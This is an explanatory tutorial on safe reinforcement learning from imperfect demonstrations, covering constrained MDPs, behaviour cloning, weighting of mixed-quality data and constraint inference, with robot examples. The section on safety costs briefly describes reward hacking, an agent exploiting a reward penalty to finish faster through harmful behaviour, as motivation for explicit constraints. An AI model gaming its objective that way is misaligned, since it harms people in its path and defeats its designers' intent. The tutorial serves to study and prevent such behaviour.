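# Safe reinforcement learning from imperfect demonstrations: improving on the demonstrator with models and constraints

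## The problem and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may cause. Sometimes the agent starts from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the task by a person, a hand-written controller or another program. Demonstrations are often imperfect because they are slow, noisy, incomplete or partly unsafe. The aim is then for the agent to do the task better than the demonstrator did, without causing harm while it learns.

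Surgical knot-tying is a good example. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Its arms are delicate and expensive, and their cable drive makes them hard to control precisely. The researchers had 100 demonstrations of one arm wrapping thread around the other. In all of them the arm stayed within the limits on where it could go, but the demonstrations were slow, about 34 time steps on average, and the researchers wanted the robot to go faster.

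One option is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator is slow, an accurate clone is slow too, and in the same work's simulated navigation tasks the clone did not improve on its demonstrations. The other option is to let the robot experiment. On the real arm, a learner that had the same demonstrations but could not predict the arm's motion almost always broke the limits.

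That second failure has a general cause. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the usual guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that from any situation some course of action eventually leads to any other. Under that assumption no mistake is permanent, and an agent can learn by heading for whatever it has tried least. Most physical systems would break before that kind of exploration had got very far. Yet copying cannot outperform the demonstrator, so to improve, the agent has to leave the demonstrated path and act where it has the least data about what is dangerous.

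### The vocabulary

The state is the information about the current situation that the agent uses to choose an action. For the knot-tying robot, it was the gripper's position in three-dimensional space. An action is something the agent can do in a given state; the robot could move its gripper by at most 1 cm. A policy, written π, is a rule for picking an action in each state, such as "always move 1 cm straight towards the goal". A policy may also be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

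After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a cost to be minimised, equivalent to a reward of −1 for each step the gripper spent outside the goal region and 0 for each step inside it. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, so a 34-step demonstration has a return of −34 and a faster knot has a higher return. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, such as one attempt at the knot. A trajectory is the ordered record of the states, actions and rewards in an episode, including where the gripper was and how it moved at each step.

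Most formulations weight early rewards more than late ones. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of the task is worth 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the run stops at the next step, so with γ = 0.95 the agent looks about 20 steps ahead, or about two seconds at a tenth of a second per step.

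The value function V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows policy π. The difference between value and reward is easiest to see where the two disagree. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides network coverage and is running low on battery. Hovering above a dense cluster of users earns a high reward now, while flying off to recharge earns less now and may earn more over the whole mission. A related quantity, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a first and following π afterwards, which lets the agent compare actions. Both satisfy a recursion. For the value function it reads

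V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over whatever is random. Many algorithms learn values by nudging each estimate towards the right-hand side of this equation after every observed step. The recursion needs the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. Real robots satisfy the assumption only roughly: if stretch in the cables affects where the arm goes next and the state leaves it out, the agent may need some memory of the past to do well.

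To find better actions, an agent has to try some that do not currently look best. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. With ε = 0.1, a 34-step run contains three or four random moves on average. These might lose a few points in a video game, but they could injure a patient if the agent controls a surgical arm, so someone has to consider where they might take the arm.

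An agent that learns offline works from a fixed dataset, recorded under some earlier policy, and does not act while it learns, so it can't cause damage during training. An agent that learns online acts, records what happens and updates its policy on the new data. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) points out that an offline agent cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes. If it overestimates the value of an action that no demonstrator took, the dataset has no data to correct the error. A natural compromise is to learn a starting policy offline and then improve it online, though most of the danger lies in the online stage.

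*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a policy or a value function directly from samples, from model-based methods, which also learn a model of the environment and can use it for planning. The core of such a model is a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Either kind of method can run offline or online. The safety argument for models is that an agent with a dynamics model can reject a bad plan before carrying it out, while a model-free policy, as Thananjeyan and colleagues argue, only reacts to its current state and cannot anticipate a violation. Model-free methods also tend to need many more interactions with the real system. The worry about a learned model is that it is least accurate where there are no data, which is where an agent trying to improve would explore.

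### Reward, safety cost and the safety budget

So far there is only one number to optimise. The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which introduces a second number at each step, the safety cost c(s, a). It records harm or rule-breaking and has nothing to do with how well the task is going. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and J_c(π) for the expected discounted sum of safety costs, both averaged over starting states. The problem is then:

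maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The safety budget d is the largest total safety cost a policy may incur. A policy that stays within it is feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest return. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the same problem offline, where the agent has only a fixed set of stored trajectories.

The constraint in this definition applies to an average over runs, so it can hold even when individual runs go badly. Other forms of constraint limit the probability of a violation instead. Wendl and colleagues discount safety costs as well as rewards, so with γ = 0.95 a harm 100 steps away would count about 0.6% as much as an immediate one. Discounting safety costs may be fine if γ is very close to 1 or the episodes are short. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*,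 avoid the issue by adding up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong requires the designer to guess in advance how much task performance should outweigh a given harm. If the penalty is too low, the agent will cause harm to finish faster. Wendl and colleagues therefore keep harm separate from task performance, using an explicit constraint to stop the agent from exploiting the reward function to score well through harmful behaviour, a problem known as reward hacking. A constraint also sets a budget that a hospital or a factory can state and check, such as "at most one collision in twenty runs", which is hard to do with a penalty of 40 reward points.

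The knot-tying work offers a little evidence here. The learner that kept breaking the limits had a very large penalty for doing so, but it also had no dynamics model, so the comparison cannot show that the penalty was at fault. Even a separate constraint covers only the harms somebody thought to include in c, and an agent can exploit a gap in the safety cost just as it can a gap in the reward.

### Three routes across a room

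To illustrate these quantities, suppose a robot has to cross a room and can take any of three routes. The demonstrator always took the long way round.

| Route | Steps | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated detour | 12 | 0 |
| Middle route | 8 | 0.02 |
| Short route | 5 | 0.15 |

The reward is −1 per step with no discounting, so completed runs have returns of −12, −8 and −5. The safety cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with at most one collision per run, so J_c for each route is its collision probability. The safety budget d is 0.05 collisions per run, which the middle route meets and the short one exceeds. The robot has recordings of the detour, but it has neither this table nor any data on the other two routes.

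### Safety during learning

The CMDP as written constrains only the final policy, not the policies the agent tries while learning. Vignola and colleagues note that many CMDP algorithms are safe only at convergence and may violate the constraint before then. They instead require that the policy π_n in every episode n satisfy J_c(π_n) ≤ d, even though the agent does not know the true dynamics.

A robot can end up with a feasible policy and still exceed the collision budget while learning it. Suppose the robot tries the short route twenty times, concludes that it is too dangerous, and settles on the middle route for good. Its final policy is feasible, but the twenty trials caused three collisions on average, and the budget allows one in that many runs.

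Wendl and colleagues define cumulative regret as the shortfall in return against the best feasible policy, summed over all episodes. They want it to be small. Some regret is acceptable during learning, but violating the safety constraint is not. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, distinguish learning safely from learning how to be safe in the future, and their setting requires both. For example, a drone must learn where the buildings are without flying into them.

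Whether it is worth requiring safety during training, as well as after it, depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, a collision wastes only computing time, so safety after training is enough if the simulator is accurate. On a surgical robot, an unsafe action can cause physical harm in any episode, so the agent must be safe during training too.

### Why the agent cannot start from nothing

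An agent that must be safe from its first episode needs some knowledge before that episode begins. Schiffer and Janson show why with a very simple control problem, in which a drone moves along a line. If the drone is at position x and applies control u, its expected next position is ax + bu, and random gusts shift it from there. The agent must keep the expected position within a safe interval without knowing a and b, the numbers that describe how the drone responds.

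Say the interval runs from −2 to 2 and the drone is at 1. The agent might do nothing, or push back towards the centre with any force it likes. Whatever u it picks, there are values of a and b that carry the drone out: if a is 3 and b is close to 0, the drone ends up near 3 regardless. With no restriction on a and b, the agent cannot certify any action. (Schiffer and Janson make the claim about the very first action. Strictly, in their set-up the drone starts at 0, where doing nothing is harmless, so the trouble begins once the first gust has moved it.)

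Now suppose the agent knows that a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.5 and 1.5. A control of −0.5 puts the expected next position between 0.15 and 0.85, which is inside the interval for all values of a and b in those ranges. These rough bounds are enough for the agent to start acting, and each action brings data that narrow them further.

Schiffer and Janson assume a known controller that is safe at the start, with a small margin, and observe that an agent unable to identify any safe controller could not learn safely at all. Vignola and colleagues make a similar assumption for more general systems. Their agent begins with an approximate dynamics model and a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must stay within the budget, with some margin, under every dynamics that the bound allows. If the real system differs from the model by more than this bound, the proof of safety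 during learning no longer applies, and the method does not alert the agent.

Demonstrations are one source of this knowledge. They show that certain actions in certain states had acceptable results, but they give no information about the rest of the state space. A simulator covers the whole state space but differs from reality by some amount, called the sim-to-real gap, which engineers have to bound. Logged data from earlier operation fall in between. Wendl and colleagues suggest fitting a model to such data and penalising the agent for going beyond what the data cover. In all these cases the starting policy has to be safe but does not have to be good, so a hundred demonstrations of slowly tied knots are still useful.

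## Examining the demonstrations and making a first policy

Before training a policy on demonstrations, it helps to know how they are imperfect. A policy cloned from a reckless demonstrator may hurt somebody on its first run. The training error can't be used to detect this danger, because it measures only how closely the policy matches the recorded actions.

### How demonstrations fall short

Some demonstrations are safe but inefficient, like the slow knots. In *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), an operator drove a mobile robot past two obstacles with a joystick. A policy cloned from ten cautious runs took an average of 36 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 17 seconds for a policy that also learned from ten fast runs. Safe but inefficient demonstrations are easy to spot in the data because their episodes are long and their safety costs are near zero.

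Other demonstrations are efficient but unsafe. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) used recordings of a simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit. The runs they classed as bad earned an average return of 2,941, against 2,502 for the good ones, but their average safety cost was 325, against 12. Selecting runs by return alone would keep the unsafe ones, so someone has to record or estimate the safety cost separately.

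Demonstrations often vary in quality, because several people recorded them or because one person's performance varied. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists fatigue and distraction as common causes. A clone copies good and bad steps in the proportion they appear in the data, and it can do worse than every demonstrator. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that predicts the average steering angle steers into the obstacle. Signs of mixed demonstrations include returns that fall into clusters and very different actions in similar states.

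Narrow coverage is harder to notice because each recording may be flawless. If all of them follow nearly the same path, the cloned policy has no examples to follow once it leaves that path. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) warn in *OSIL* that a policy may then hallucinate actions in states that the data underrepresent. Returns and safety costs don't reveal these gaps, so the useful check is to plot the states in the recordings and compare them with the states that a slip or a different starting position could put the robot in.

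The safety rule may also have changed since the demonstrations were recorded. Suppose a delivery robot's demonstrators kept one metre away from pedestrians and the operator now requires two. A cloned policy will keep only one metre away, and the old safety costs will show no violation until someone recomputes them under the new rule. Different demonstrators may also have followed different rules at the same time. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes earlier work that models a dataset as a mixture of such experts, though inferring an unknown constraint is a separate problem.

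### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and actions as labels. It chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

minimise −E[ log π(a|s) ], averaged over the recorded pairs (s, a).

Behavior cloning needs no reward, safety cost or interaction with the robot. Its weakness is that supervised learning depends on inputs being similar in training and in use, but the cloned policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next, and these may differ from the states in the demonstrations.

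Suppose the clone picks a wrong action in 1% of steps, independently. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%, so it makes at least one error in 63% of runs. For a 34-step knot, it makes at least one error in 29% of runs. An error may put the robot in a state that no demonstrator visited, where its error rate may be far higher than 1%. Researchers call these compounding errors because they lead to more errors.

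Ross and Bagnell bounded the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let the task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's average error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

expected total cost of the clone ≤ expected total cost of the demonstrator + εT².

The bound has two factors of T because the clone could make its first error at any of T steps, and that error could spoil all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is uninformative because it equals 100, the most that any policy could incur. The bound describes the worst case, and a clone that drifts slightly and recovers will do much better.

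Interactive correction reduces the second factor. The clone acts, and the demonstrator labels the states it reached with the action they would have taken there. The clone then trains on those labels too, so it learns what to do after its own mistakes. If each mistake adds at most u to the total cost before the clone recovers, the extra cost is about uεT, which grows only linearly with the task length T. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 10. The clone has to reach bad states before anyone can label them, so on a real robot a person must be ready to step in.

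The joystick experiment suggests that cloning safe runs is not enough to make a policy safe. The clone of the ten cautious runs failed in two of ten trials and spent 3.8% of its time steps too close to an obstacle. Compounding error is a likely cause, although Seo and colleagues did not isolate it.

### Weighting and ranking demonstrations of mixed quality

If the recordings vary in quality, one fix is to give the better steps more weight. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, proposed giving each state-action pair x a confidence score r(x), the probability that x comes from an optimal demonstration. People score a small part of the data and a classifier predicts the remaining scores, which can be cheaper than collecting optimal demonstrations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations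 with Varying Optimality*, instead learned the scores together with the policy, by training on the weighted data, evaluating the result and adjusting the weights.

PN-GAIL is a more recent version of the idea, and its objective shows what weighting can and cannot correct. It starts from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator's output D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x came from the learner and not from a demonstration. The learner earns a reward of −log D(x), so it does well where its behaviour passes for a demonstrator's. The discriminator maximises the following expression and the learner minimises it:

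GAIL: E_learner[ log D ] + E_demo[ log(1 − D) ]

Wu and colleagues' two-step method, 2IWIL, multiplies the second term by the confidence, divided by the share η of optimal data:

2IWIL: E_learner[ log D ] + E_demo[ (r/η) log(1 − D) ]

Liu and colleagues object that frequency can swamp confidence. Take a state with two recorded actions, one with confidence 0.8 and one with confidence 0.2, and suppose the worse action appears five times as often. Its total weight is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, which exceeds the better action's 0.8. They therefore add a term for the bad share of each pair:

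PN-GAIL: E_learner[ log D ] + E_demo[ r log(1 − D) ] + E_demo[ (1 − r) log D ]

The new term trains the discriminator to treat that share as if the learner had produced it, and this lowers the reward. If p is how often x appears in the demonstrations and q is how often the learner produces it, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = ((1 − r)p + q) / (p + q).

The reward cannot exceed −log(1 − r), however large p becomes. This upper bound is 0.22 for the worse action and 1.61 for the better one, whereas the reward under 2IWIL has no upper bound.

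In the two-action example, the three policies can be found by solving for the point where the learner gains nothing from switching. A plain clone takes the worse action 83% of the time, 2IWIL 56% and PN-GAIL 28%. The 56% is a mistake if confidence means something closer to quality, as it does when the labels are rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If confidence is instead the probability that a pair came from an optimal demonstration, then the optimal demonstrators took that action 56% of the time, and 2IWIL has recovered their behaviour exactly.

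Liu and colleagues used rescaled rewards as confidence labels for Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a pole. They mixed demonstrations from a mediocre policy and an optimal policy in a 4:1 ratio, and labeled only 20% of the data. Their method, PN-GAIL, learned a nearly optimal policy on Pendulum, while the other methods failed. It also had the highest return on all five other simulated tasks. Part of the gain came from a better classifier, which cut the average error in predicted confidence from 0.213 to 0.056 on a four-legged walker. But the experiments measured only return, and the learner has to act in the environment throughout training, so using the method on a real robot would require a separate safeguard.

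Ranking asks less of the person doing the labelling, who only has to say which of two runs is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues used this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), with a method called T-REX. It learns a reward function whose total R over each run agrees with the ranking, using

P(run i is better than run j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

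If the learned rewards for two runs total 3 and 1, the model gives an 88% probability that the first run is better. Because the learned reward also applies to behaviour better than anything in the data, an agent that maximises it can outperform the best demonstrator. This is risky because the reward is a guess outside the data, and Liu and colleagues note that T-REX needs many ranked runs to generalise. A successor, D-REX, generates ranked runs by adding noise to a cloned policy and assuming that more noise makes the runs worse. This assumption can fail if some of the demonstrations were already random.

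Neither approach suits a robot that must not experiment. DemoDICE, which Kim, Seo and colleagues published in 2022, works offline from a few expert runs and a large set of mixed quality. It looks for a policy whose distribution d, meaning how often the policy visits each state-action pair, is close to the experts' distribution but not too far from that of the mixed data. It then clones the recorded steps, weighting each by the ratio of d to the mixed data's distribution. Several methods that learn from bad demonstrations build on this idea.

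### Learning from runs marked as bad

Accident reports and traffic violations are often easier to collect than perfect demonstrations. They also need only one label per run, whereas a safety cost needs a number at every step. The learner gets a small set of runs labelled bad and a large unlabelled set that contains both good and bad runs.

SafeDICE, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), subtracts the bad behaviour from the mixture. If a share b of the unlabelled data is bad, then

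d_good = (d_unlabelled − b·d_bad) / (1 − b).

Suppose an action makes up 30% of the unlabelled data and 50% of the bad data, and half the unlabelled data is bad. The action then makes up (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 10% of the good data, so the policy should choose it about 10% of the time. This calculation assumes each unlabelled run is either clearly good or clearly bad, but real drivers' mistakes range from braking slightly late to running a red light.

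In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal and colleagues learn a safety cost for each step from labels on whole runs. They repeatedly draw one group of K runs from the bad set and another from the unlabelled set, and train the cost so that the bad group has the higher average total. The comparison is informative if the unlabelled group contains at least one good run. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is good, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.1, the probability is 57% for groups of eight and practically 100% for groups of 128, the size they used. They then clone the unlabelled runs, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is the run's total learned cost. With their β of 0.5, one extra unit of C cuts a run's weight by a factor of about seven.

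They tested this on six tasks from DSRL, a public collection of logged runs for offline safe reinforcement learning, with 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones per task. For comparison, they trained a reference policy on the true rewards and safety costs. On the four-legged walker, SafeMIL's safety cost was 0.9 above the reference, compared with 25.7 for the best other method, and SafeMIL kept 95% of the reference's return. On a navigation task that involves driving in circles near a boundary, SafeMIL's safety cost was 39.2 above the reference, compared with 4.8 for a version of T-REX. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times across the six tasks, but that figure compares distances from the reference, not numbers of violations. Another method did better than SafeMIL on two of the six tasks.

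OSIL drops the requirement that unlabelled runs be either good or bad, and assumes only that they earn high returns. It learns a safety cost from comparisons between runs and uses it to estimate Q_c(s, a), the counterpart of Q(s, a) for safety costs. The policy minimises

−E[ log π(a|s) ] + α·E[ Q_c(s₀, π(s₀)) ],

where s₀ is a starting state. The first term is ordinary cloning and the second penalises expected harm. The weight α rises automatically when the policy's actions look costlier than the recorded ones. The justification for cloning is a theorem that a policy close to the demonstrators cannot earn much less than they do. The theorem is loose: with γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 20 times the largest advantage of any single action even when the two policies differ by only 0.01 in KL divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions. It also gives the policy no reason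 to earn more than the demonstrators. OSIL can pick out the safer of their habits, but going faster than they did would take something else.

On the same six tasks, with differently chosen data, OSIL was on average nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative. On the circling task it still beat every other method when 20% of the bad runs were mislabelled, though it got worse as the bad set shrank from 50 runs to five. In one experiment the bad set also contained runs that earned little reward, and no method learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a robot can fail at a task in many ways, such as standing still or wandering off in any direction, and a small set of examples cannot cover them all. A bad set should therefore contain enough examples of one recognisable kind of harm.

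DexDICE combines two kinds of expert, one safe but possibly slow and the other fast but possibly unsafe. A compromise between their two distributions would make the robot somewhat slow and somewhat unsafe. Seo and colleagues instead look for the distribution d that solves

minimise KL(d ‖ d_fast) subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_safe(s, a) = 0.

In each state, the policy may take only actions that the safe expert took there at least once, but it may take them at any frequency. If the cautious driver accelerated on an open stretch in one run out of ten, DexDICE can do so in every run. To find the permitted state-action pairs, Seo and colleagues train a classifier to separate safe data from unlabelled data, and set its threshold so that it rejects about 1% of the safe expert's own steps.

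The joystick experiment used 114 recorded runs, ten of them marked as cautious and ten as fast, and included ten tests of each policy.

| Policy | Trials that reached the goal without a collision | Seconds to goal | Time steps too close to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 | 3.8% |
| Clone of steps classified as safe | 6 of 10 | 15.8 | 6.4% |
| DemoDICE variant | 8 of 10 | 15.9 | 0.7% |
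| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 | 0% |

DexDICE was about as fast as the fastest policies and had no violations. Ten successes in ten trials are encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. In simulation, DexDICE stayed within the safety budget on 31 of 38 tasks, while plain cloning of the fast expert did so on five. A DemoDICE variant that stayed close to the safe expert did so on 32, but with lower average returns. The experiments therefore support the claim that DexDICE gives up less performance for safety than cautious imitation does, but they do not show that it is safer.

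Seo and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to the permitted pairs never enters the unsafe region, assuming that everything the safe expert did was safe and that the classifier's error is small. The policy that ran on the robot is not strictly confined to those pairs, because it draws its actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability. Moving each proposed action to the nearest permitted one brings the policy closer to the ideal, but some states may have no permitted action.

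### Training a cautious policy offline

If the log includes rewards and safety costs, an agent can estimate the values of recorded actions, rather than only reweight them, and join the good part of one run to the good part of another. But the values of actions missing from the log are guesses, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. For example, if ten untried actions each have a true value of −10, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will be about −7 on average.

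*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of state-action pairs that do not appear in the log. This is a form of pessimism, which means judging an option by the worst outcome consistent with the data. Estimates of a safety cost have to be raised instead, so that unfamiliar actions look more harmful. A penalty can also be based on how uncertain a learned dynamics model's predictions are.

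Implicit Q-learning learns values without evaluating actions outside the log. As described in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), it fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) and fits V(s) to the Q-values of the logged actions in s. The squared error in fitting V has weight τ where Q exceeds V and 1 − τ where Q is below V. If two equally common actions have values of −12 and −8, then τ = 0.5 gives their average, −10, and τ = 0.9 gives −8.4. A higher τ therefore brings V closer to the value of the best logged action. The policy is then trained to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q-values exceed V.

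*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) extends this update to problems with a safety budget. A value function usually estimates a discounted sum, so *C2IQL* trains a separate model to recover the undiscounted safety cost from it. *C2IQL* also takes the budget as an input, so an operator can tighten it without retraining the policy.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, is more direct. It counts how often the logged data contain each action in each state. If an action's count is below a threshold, the new policy gives it the same probability as the logged policy did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

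Suppose the robot with three routes across a room now has a log of 100 crossings: 60 by the detour, 38 by the middle route and two by the short one. The short route's true collision probability is 15%, but there is a 72% chance that both of its logged crossings were made without a collision. In that case the route looks fast and harmless, and a naive learner takes it every time. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 leaves the short route at 2% of crossings and moves the other 98% to the middle route, which improves the average return from about −10.3 to −7.9.

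The collision probability also rises, from about 1.1% to 2.3%. That happens to be within the 5% budget, but SPIBB does not check the budget. It guarantees with high probability that the new policy's return is at most slightly worse than the logged policy's, but this guarantee does not cover a separate safety cost. If the logged policy was itself unsafe, staying close to it does not help, and the new policy has to be free to move away from it.

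*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier methods struggle even when the safety costs are known, possibly because of errors in the value estimates or instability in the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that the algorithm gives to safety costs. Its own method switches between several trained policies and was safe on 34 of 38 DSRL tasks. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that in unfamiliar states an offline policy may break the constraint or become too cautious to be useful.

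Offline training cannot certify that a policy will be safe in states the log does not cover, and the log may not have enough data even for the states it does cover. To conclude with 95% confidence that a route's collision probability is below 5%, an engineer needs 59 clean crossings in a row. The log has only 38 crossings by the middle route. Researchers can find out which of their policies fail by running them in a simulator, but a log alone does not allow this. A team without a trustworthy simulator has to treat the offline policy's safety as a hypothesis and have a person or a fallback policy ready to take over during the policy's first real runs.

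### Discard, reweight or keep as warnings

Discarding bad demonstrations is the simplest choice, and it is reasonable if plenty of good ones remain. When good ones are scarce, it can hurt performance. Of the four policies in the table, the clone trained only on steps classified as safe had the most failures. On the simulated tasks, the same approach met the safety budget on only 19 of 38, with lower average returns than DexDICE. Discarding demonstrations also doesn't fix narrow coverage, and probably makes it worse.

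Reweighting suits demonstrations that differ mainly in skill. It needs defensible confidence scores or rankings, which should not be based on return alone if the fastest runs are also the most dangerous. Once the safety rule changes, old scores are out of date, so the safety costs need recomputing before anyone decides which runs are good.

Keeping bad runs as warnings makes sense when they show a specific harm that the team can recognise but would struggle to express as a formula. The evidence suggests that a few dozen examples work better than a handful, and it is better to leave out runs that were merely incompetent. The learner may still cause harms that are missing from the examples, because it has not been trained to avoid them.

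The recordings are worth storing whichever choice the team makes. A run that ends in a collision is a poor example of what the robot should do, but it contains accurate measurements of how the robot moved, often in states that a careful demonstrator would avoid.

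## Stating the safety constraint or inferring it from demonstrations

Before an agent can safely improve on its demonstrations, someone has to decide what it must not do and how strictly that rule applies. The form of the constraint matters as much as the harm it covers, because the same safety cost can lead to quite different policies when it is constrained in different ways.

### Three forms of constraint

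The CMDP limits the expected total safety cost:

E[ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

A chance constraint on whole trajectories limits how often a run may exceed the budget:

P( Σ c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of bad runs that the designer tolerates. A condition on every state involves no total at all. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as

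P( c(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 ) = 1 at every time step t,

where c is positive whenever the agent breaks the rule, for example the force it applies minus the permitted force.

To see how these differ, suppose a surgical gripper presses on tissue during 100-step episodes, and the safety cost of each step is the force in newtons. The budget is 100, δ is 0.05, and the limit per step is 2 N.

| Behaviour | Expected total at most 100 | Total at most 100 in 95% of runs | At most 2 N at every step |
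|---|---|---|---|
| 3 N throughout in 10% of runs, no contact in the rest | Met (30) | Broken | Broken |
| 20 N throughout in 1% of runs, 0.9 N throughout in the rest | Broken (109) | Met | Broken |
| 1.5 N throughout every run | Broken (150) | Broken | Met |

An expected-cost constraint averages over runs, so harmless runs can offset harmful ones. A chance constraint limits the probability of a harmful run but not the severity of the harm. The per-step limit rules out every spike, but it would allow the gripper to press on the tissue indefinitely.

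The differences shrink when the budget is zero. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint soft if its budget is positive and hard if it is zero. If safety costs are never negative, their average can be zero only when practically every run has zero cost, so a hard constraint amounts to a condition on every state. In the room with three routes, it would leave the robot only the detour. When random disturbances are large, there may be no policy that satisfies a hard constraint. A chance constraint is then more realistic, and a planner with a dynamics model can check it by simulating many runs.

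### Spending the budget on a dangerous route

The middle route across the room causes 0.02 collisions per run, which leaves 0.03 of the 0.05 budget unspent. An agent that maximises return under an expected-cost constraint will use that remainder. Suppose it takes the short route with probability p and the middle route otherwise. It spends the budget exactly when

0.15p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.03/0.13 ≈ 0.23.

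The average length is then 0.23 × 5 + 0.77 × 8 ≈ 7.3 steps, while the best single route within the budget takes 8. Algorithms usually find such a mixture by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier on collisions until collisions just reach the budget.

So the optimal policy takes a route with a 15% collision probability in almost a quarter of its runs, and those runs cause about 70% of its collisions. Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the risk. A warehouse owner who pays for dented shelves may care only about the average collision rate, but a person in the room when the robot picks the short route faces a 15% risk of a collision.

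Requiring 95% of runs to be free of collisions would not help, because each run has at most one collision and the requirement is therefore equivalent to the expected-cost constraint. The designer has to apply the 5% limit after the robot has chosen its route. The short route then exceeds the limit, so the robot always takes the middle one, which adds 0.7 steps per run.

### Inferring a prohibition from an avoided shortcut

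All of this assumes that someone can write c down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. Nobody would think to tell a human helper this, and it is hard to express as a formula. Constraint inference tries to recover such rules from what demonstrators avoided. If a shortcut would have earned more reward and a competent demonstrator did not take it, the shortcut probably broke a rule.

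*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) treats inferring the constraint as a search problem. The method requires a model of how the system moves and the objective the demonstrator was minimising, such as path length. It samples trajectories that reach the same goal with a lower objective value. If the demonstration was the best safe trajectory, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The method then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one cell on each sampled trajectory and none that the demonstrator entered. To identify individual unsafe points, it can change a single point of a demonstration. If the altered trajectory has a lower objective value, the new point must be unsafe.

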